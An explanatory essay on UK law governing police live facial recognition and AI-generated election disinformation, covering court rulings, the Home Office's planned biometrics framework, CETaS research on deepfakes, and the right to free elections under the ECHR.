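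### Does existing law suffice?

The police argue that they need the technology now. In June 2026 the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, warned that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The government's best figures come from Croydon in south London, where the Met tested fixed cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office credits the cameras with 173 arrests, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year.

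The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, although officers might have caught some of them anyway. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office gives no figure for a similar area without cameras. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had apparently broken no rule, so people could disagree about whether stopping them was useful supervision.

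The strongest legal support for the police came in April 2026, in the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of The Metropolis* (2026). Near London Bridge in February 2024, the Met's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024. They argued that it still gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

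The judges disagreed. The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a particular person will be present. For crime hotspots, it lists five categories of people who can go on a watchlist. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026), William Page of Birmingham Law School explains how the Met identifies the hotspots. It divides London into a grid of hexagons, scores each using three years of crime data, and picks those in the top quarter for the local police command. Officers also draw on "operational experience", which the court took to mean the Met's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

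These rules answer the "who" and "where" questions from *Bridges*, and they weaken Ní Loideáin's legal argument. If a force can meet the legality requirement by writing a good policy, Article 8 does not require Parliament to legislate. The rules are also broader than they sound, because the Met ranks hexagons within each local command, so even the safest part of London has crime hotspots.

But the case also illustrates her point about the limits of litigation. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the public sector equality duty, so the court did not decide either question. It declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, saying that would be speculation. Page also notes that the Met may have used the same watchlist in two places. The judges did not pursue this because they were reviewing the policy, not how officers applied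 it.

The threat of litigation also didn't produce good rules quickly. Big Brother Watch says in *Facial recognition fight* that the Met reviewed its policy only after the claim began, and then removed victims and associates of wanted people from the categories eligible for a watchlist. The Met later paid Thompson a settlement. Thompson said he would seek to appeal the judgment. Even if the ruling stands, it concerns one force's policy, which a future commissioner could rewrite without a vote in Parliament.

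More simply, the argument about delay is weak because the police have not had to wait. The Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025 without a dedicated statute, and it could have kept using the cameras while Parliament debated one. Some academic opinion has also shifted. Asress Gikay of Brunel University argued for gradual reform in *Regulating use by law enforcement authorities of live facial recognition technology* in 2023. By January 2026, in his *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, he recommended an Act with general rules and safeguards, supported by more detailed regulations that ministers could update as technology changed.

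### The government's plans

The Home Office announced in November that it would legislate on police use of biometrics, after a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. It called the current rules a "vast patchwork", and Ní Loideáin had also called them a patchwork. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use biometrics, and a single independent oversight body to replace the existing ones. The new body could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. The police would have a binding code of practice, and private companies would have a separate one.

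The police could use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people could be in the area. Bridges had asked for something similar in 2019. But with a long enough watchlist, someone on it could be in almost any busy street, so the strength of this limit depends heavily on its wording.

The plans also meet some of the demands in the CETaS paper. Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race would become compulsory. It is less clear how the law would deal with inferential systems, although the Home Office had asked about them in its consultation. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), the academic project PROBabLE Futures proposed sorting police technologies into low, medium and high risk. It wanted an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance, and the police to use only certified products for them. The Home Office's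 announcement describes a watchdog that advises, scrutinises and enforces, but does not require the police to get its permission first. The announcement also includes no duty to publish match thresholds.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies in England and Wales. He welcomed the plans on 17 November, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, whether the oversight body would have enough money, and who would decide whether a technology worked and was acceptable. He had also seen differences in how forces used live facial recognition.

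The Scottish government intends to make sure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). In England and Wales, by contrast, the government is paying £11 million to triple the number of camera vans before the new rules exist. The rules are due to form part of a Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet introduced when Webster made his statement. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, which will examine whether such systems deliver the benefits forces expect.

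## What CETaS found about AI and UK elections, and who wrote it

CETaS, which published the biometrics study, also published three papers on AI and elections in 2024. Ní Loideáin is not among the named authors of any of them. The papers share the main title *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, and their subtitles and authors are:

- *The Threat to the UK General Election* (May 2024), by Sam Stockwell, Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop
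- *Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections* (September 2024), by Stockwell alone
- *Safeguarding Future Elections* (November 2024), by Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran

The author names for the May paper come from a citation in a blog post, That Tech Dive's *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024), and those for the November paper come from an Australian law firm's review, Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Stockwell prepared *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* for a parliamentary committee in January 2025, and it cites the September paper under his name only. Stockwell and Hughes co-wrote the biometrics study with Ní Loideáin. Nothing identifies her as an author of the election papers, so their findings are not evidence of what she thinks.

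### The 2024 findings

For the May paper, the researchers looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. They found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election*. That is about one in six, but the share among completed elections was probably higher, because the 112 included some that had not happened yet.

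They found no clear evidence that results had differed significantly from the polls, the news site TechInformed reported. This comparison could only reveal a large effect, because polls are often wrong by a few points. It would also miss the effect of a fake that spread early enough to change the polls themselves. The researchers were more worried about indirect damage, such as voters no longer knowing what was real and politicians exploiting AI disinformation. In *Ticking Time Bomb*, Stockwell and Babuta (2024) urged the Electoral Commission and the communications regulator, Ofcom, to act before the general election in July.

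The September paper covered June and July 2024, when the UK, France and the European Parliament held elections. Stockwell identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio of real people) in the UK campaign. He found 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections*. These counts don't show how many people saw each case. For the UK election, CETaS monitored published reports of AI use, so it could easily have missed fakes that spread only in private message groups.

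Most of the misleading AI content that went viral in the UK came from members of the public, although networks linked to the Russian government did use xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages. The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, an article on the lessons of the campaign, adds that many of these members of the public said they were joking or trolling. A new law aimed at hostile states would therefore miss most of the UK cases, while a broad one would also cover a good deal of satire.

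The November report examined the US presidential election. The researchers found far more viral AI disinformation there than in the earlier elections they had studied, though they still called the volume "relatively moderate". Stockwell told the committee that, across 2024, CETaS had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected a result. He gave two reasons. There was much less misleading AI content than ordinary misinformation, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

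The first reason is fairly convincing. The second deals only with persuasion, but a fake can also affect an election by making a party's existing supporters more or less likely to vote.

Some of the harm in the UK campaign had little to do with the result. People claimed a Reform UK candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked edited with AI. He was real, but he received online abuse. Stockwell cites the case to warn that exaggerated talk about AI can itself encourage conspiracy theories.

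Others made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, many of whom said the clips had distressed them or made them feel sick. Stockwell describes these as part of a trend of using deepfakes to harass women and girls, and warns that more cases could discourage women from standing for election. He gives no figures for women who have decided against standing. A study of vote shares could not detect this harm, because vote shares only cover people who stood.

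AI also had legitimate uses. Fact-checkers used it to sort politicians' claims by urgency, and climate campaigners made an openly satirical deepfake to complain that the election debates had neglected the environment. One candidate campaigned through a chatbot called AI Steve, which recorded voters' questions and turned them into policy proposals with the help of volunteers.

### What CETaS wanted the law to do

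CETaS divided its recommendations into four areas: making deceptive content harder to produce, limiting its spread, reducing its influence on the people who see it, and helping the public to expose it. The main legal proposals were:

- The Ministry of Justice should review whether electoral law, most of it older than the technology, can deter AI-enabled threats. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* reports that CETaS wanted the review to include defamation and privacy law.
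- The government should work with Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to find gaps in their powers.
- Parliament should amend the Elections Act 2022 so that any digitally edited campaign advert carries a record of how it was edited and by whom.
- Social media companies should have to give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns, as Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, explains.

The advertising proposal would close a gap. The 2022 act requires online campaign material to carry an imprint, a label identifying it as election material, but campaigners do not have to disclose that they have edited it. But the new rule would mainly affect parties and candidates who were already trying to obey the law. It would do little about anonymous users who post fake videos as jokes, and they produced much of what went viral in 2024.

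Data access may be the more useful reform, because without it researchers have to rely on the cases people happen to report. CETaS also called for compulsory lessons on deepfakes in primary and secondary schools. One reason to make them compulsory, according to the technology news site DIGIT, is that surveys found very few people had used the existing resources that could help them resist disinformation.

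### How the threat has changed since 2024

In November 2025 CETaS published a follow-up, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, again by Stockwell alone. More than 100 national elections were due that year. Stockwell (2025) describes people misusing AI in recent elections to run financial scams, discourage voting, and make disinformation that was harder to debunk. The actions of some political parties had made matters worse, as had attempts to "poison" chatbots by planting false material in the data they draw on. As a result, voters who ask a chatbot a neutral question may get propaganda in reply.

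A video from Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 shows how someone might use a deepfake to reduce turnout. In it, a fake Catherine Connolly announced that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing, and urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly won, but the video could have done damage without changing anyone's political opinions.

The Electoral Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, cited this video at a conference in October 2026 and said a similar one in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes". He was explaining a pilot the commission had run during the local elections in May. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that an AI system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff checked these, judged ten to be seriously misleading, and referred those ten to social media companies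 or the police. Rangarajan said the posts had not had a large effect.

Staff therefore referred about one in fifteen of the flagged posts, a manageable workload for a small team. The figures do not include the number of deepfakes the system missed, which matters more for a warning service. The ten posts also cannot be compared directly with the 16 cases from 2024, because CETaS was counting viral content in a general election. Local elections were a sensible choice, though. Stockwell had warned that they could be more vulnerable than national ones, because voters may be more open-minded about local candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

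The commission now wants to warn candidates within three hours of a deepfake appearing, since a fake can go viral in about that time. It would not wait to identify the culprit, which can take months. The warning would help a candidate deny the fake quickly, but the commission would still depend on others to remove the video. Rangarajan also said that other organisations could probably do large-scale social media monitoring better than the commission.

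Rangarajan was also concerned about the platforms. The commission believes it has detected signs that at least one social network's algorithm favoured some political views over others at election time. He did not name the company, and said that UK law had no solution for the problem.

### The law on political deepfakes

Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, explains that current UK law does little about political deepfakes. The Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexual ones. A politician can sue for defamation over others, but this is expensive and often requires finding out who runs an anonymous account. There seem to have been no prosecutions for malicious communications over political deepfakes, partly because the legal threshold is high.

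The Conservative MP George Freeman discovered these limits in October 2025, when a fake video falsely claimed he was defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who told him the video did not meet the legal test for a crime.

Parliament could change this through the Representation of the People Bill, which would also lower the voting age to 16. The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026) reports that the bill completed its Commons stages in September 2026 and that the Lords sent it to committee after a debate on 14 September. Several peers have since called for a ban on AI-generated fakes of politicians and candidates. The government rejected the idea at the end of November, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. The bill is still before the Lords.

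This is a better argument against making platforms remove every fake automatically than against creating a criminal offence. In Freeman's case nobody needed detection software, because he knew whether he was defecting. Prosecutors could often use testimony from the person in a video to prove it was false, although identifying its maker would still be difficult.

A general ban would also threaten satire, which is a more serious problem. A narrower offence could cover fakes that give false information about when or how to vote, or about whether a candidate is still standing. Such fakes seldom have any value as political comment, and Rangarajan wants the commission to concentrate on them.

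Another proposal, an amendment tabled by Lord Doyle, would extend the ban on political adverts on television and radio to online video and audio, including YouTube and smart speakers. The Lords had not considered it by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*. The amendment would not affect a fake that an ordinary user posts without paying to promote it.

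### Does the Convention require states to act?

Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the ECHR requires states to hold free elections to their legislatures. In January 2025 the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) published a report, produced with the think tank Demos, on whether this also obliges states to protect elections from the misuse of generative AI. Solicitors Journal's *Hogan Lovells examines AI's impact on electoral integrity* says Charles Brasted, a partner at the firm, led the work. The lawyers were concerned with deepfakes that mislead people about candidates, political issues, or where and when to vote.

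In *Bridges*, Edward Bridges complained about something the police had done, whereas a voter who relied on this right would be complaining that the government had failed to stop somebody else. Lawyers call a duty to protect people in this way a positive obligation. Hogan Lovells and Demos therefore had to consider freedom of expression too, because a government that removes false political statements may also remove true or merely offensive ones.

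The Strasbourg court addressed the question six months later in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025). Three former MPs, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, argued that the UK had failed to investigate credible allegations of Russian interference, but the court found no violation. According to their solicitors, Leigh Day, the allegations concerned the Scottish independence referendum of 2014, the Brexit vote of 2016 and the 2019 general election.

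But the court accepted for the first time that disinformation can engage the right to free elections, as the journal article *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections* points out. States may have to act where there is a real risk that interference will curtail the "very essence" of the right and deprive it of its effectiveness. The court left governments a wide choice of measures. The University of Southampton's *Free Elections and "Turning Down the Noise" on Online Platforms* attributes this to the lack of a European consensus on what states should do, and notes that the court also stressed how hard it is to measure disinformation's effects.

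The Convention may require governments to protect elections from AI-made falsehoods, but only when the danger is grave. The CETaS findings for 2024 fall far short of that threshold, and a British voter would probably lose a case that relied on them. Governments also have an advantage because a claimant must show a serious risk, which researchers struggle to measure. A convincing fake announcement on the morning of a close general election that the vote was cancelled would make a much stronger case, particularly if the government had ignored warnings.

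The right does not usually cover local elections, referendums, or the election of a president without real power over legislation, according to the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*. It would therefore not normally apply to council elections like those in which the Electoral Commission tested its system, and probably not to the Irish election in which the fake Connolly video appeared.

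Judge András Jakab agreed with the result in *Bradshaw* but wanted the court to give states more precise guidance, Courthouse News reported. He saw the case as being about how democracies defend themselves. Without clearer rules, a government can meet its duty with fairly modest measures, and can also cite that duty to justify restricting speech.

A politician who appears in a sexual deepfake may find Article 8, the right to respect for private life, more useful than the right to free elections. The Strasbourg court has long held that Article 8 can require states to protect people from one another as well as from the authorities. She could bring a claim under it whether or not the video had affected any votes.
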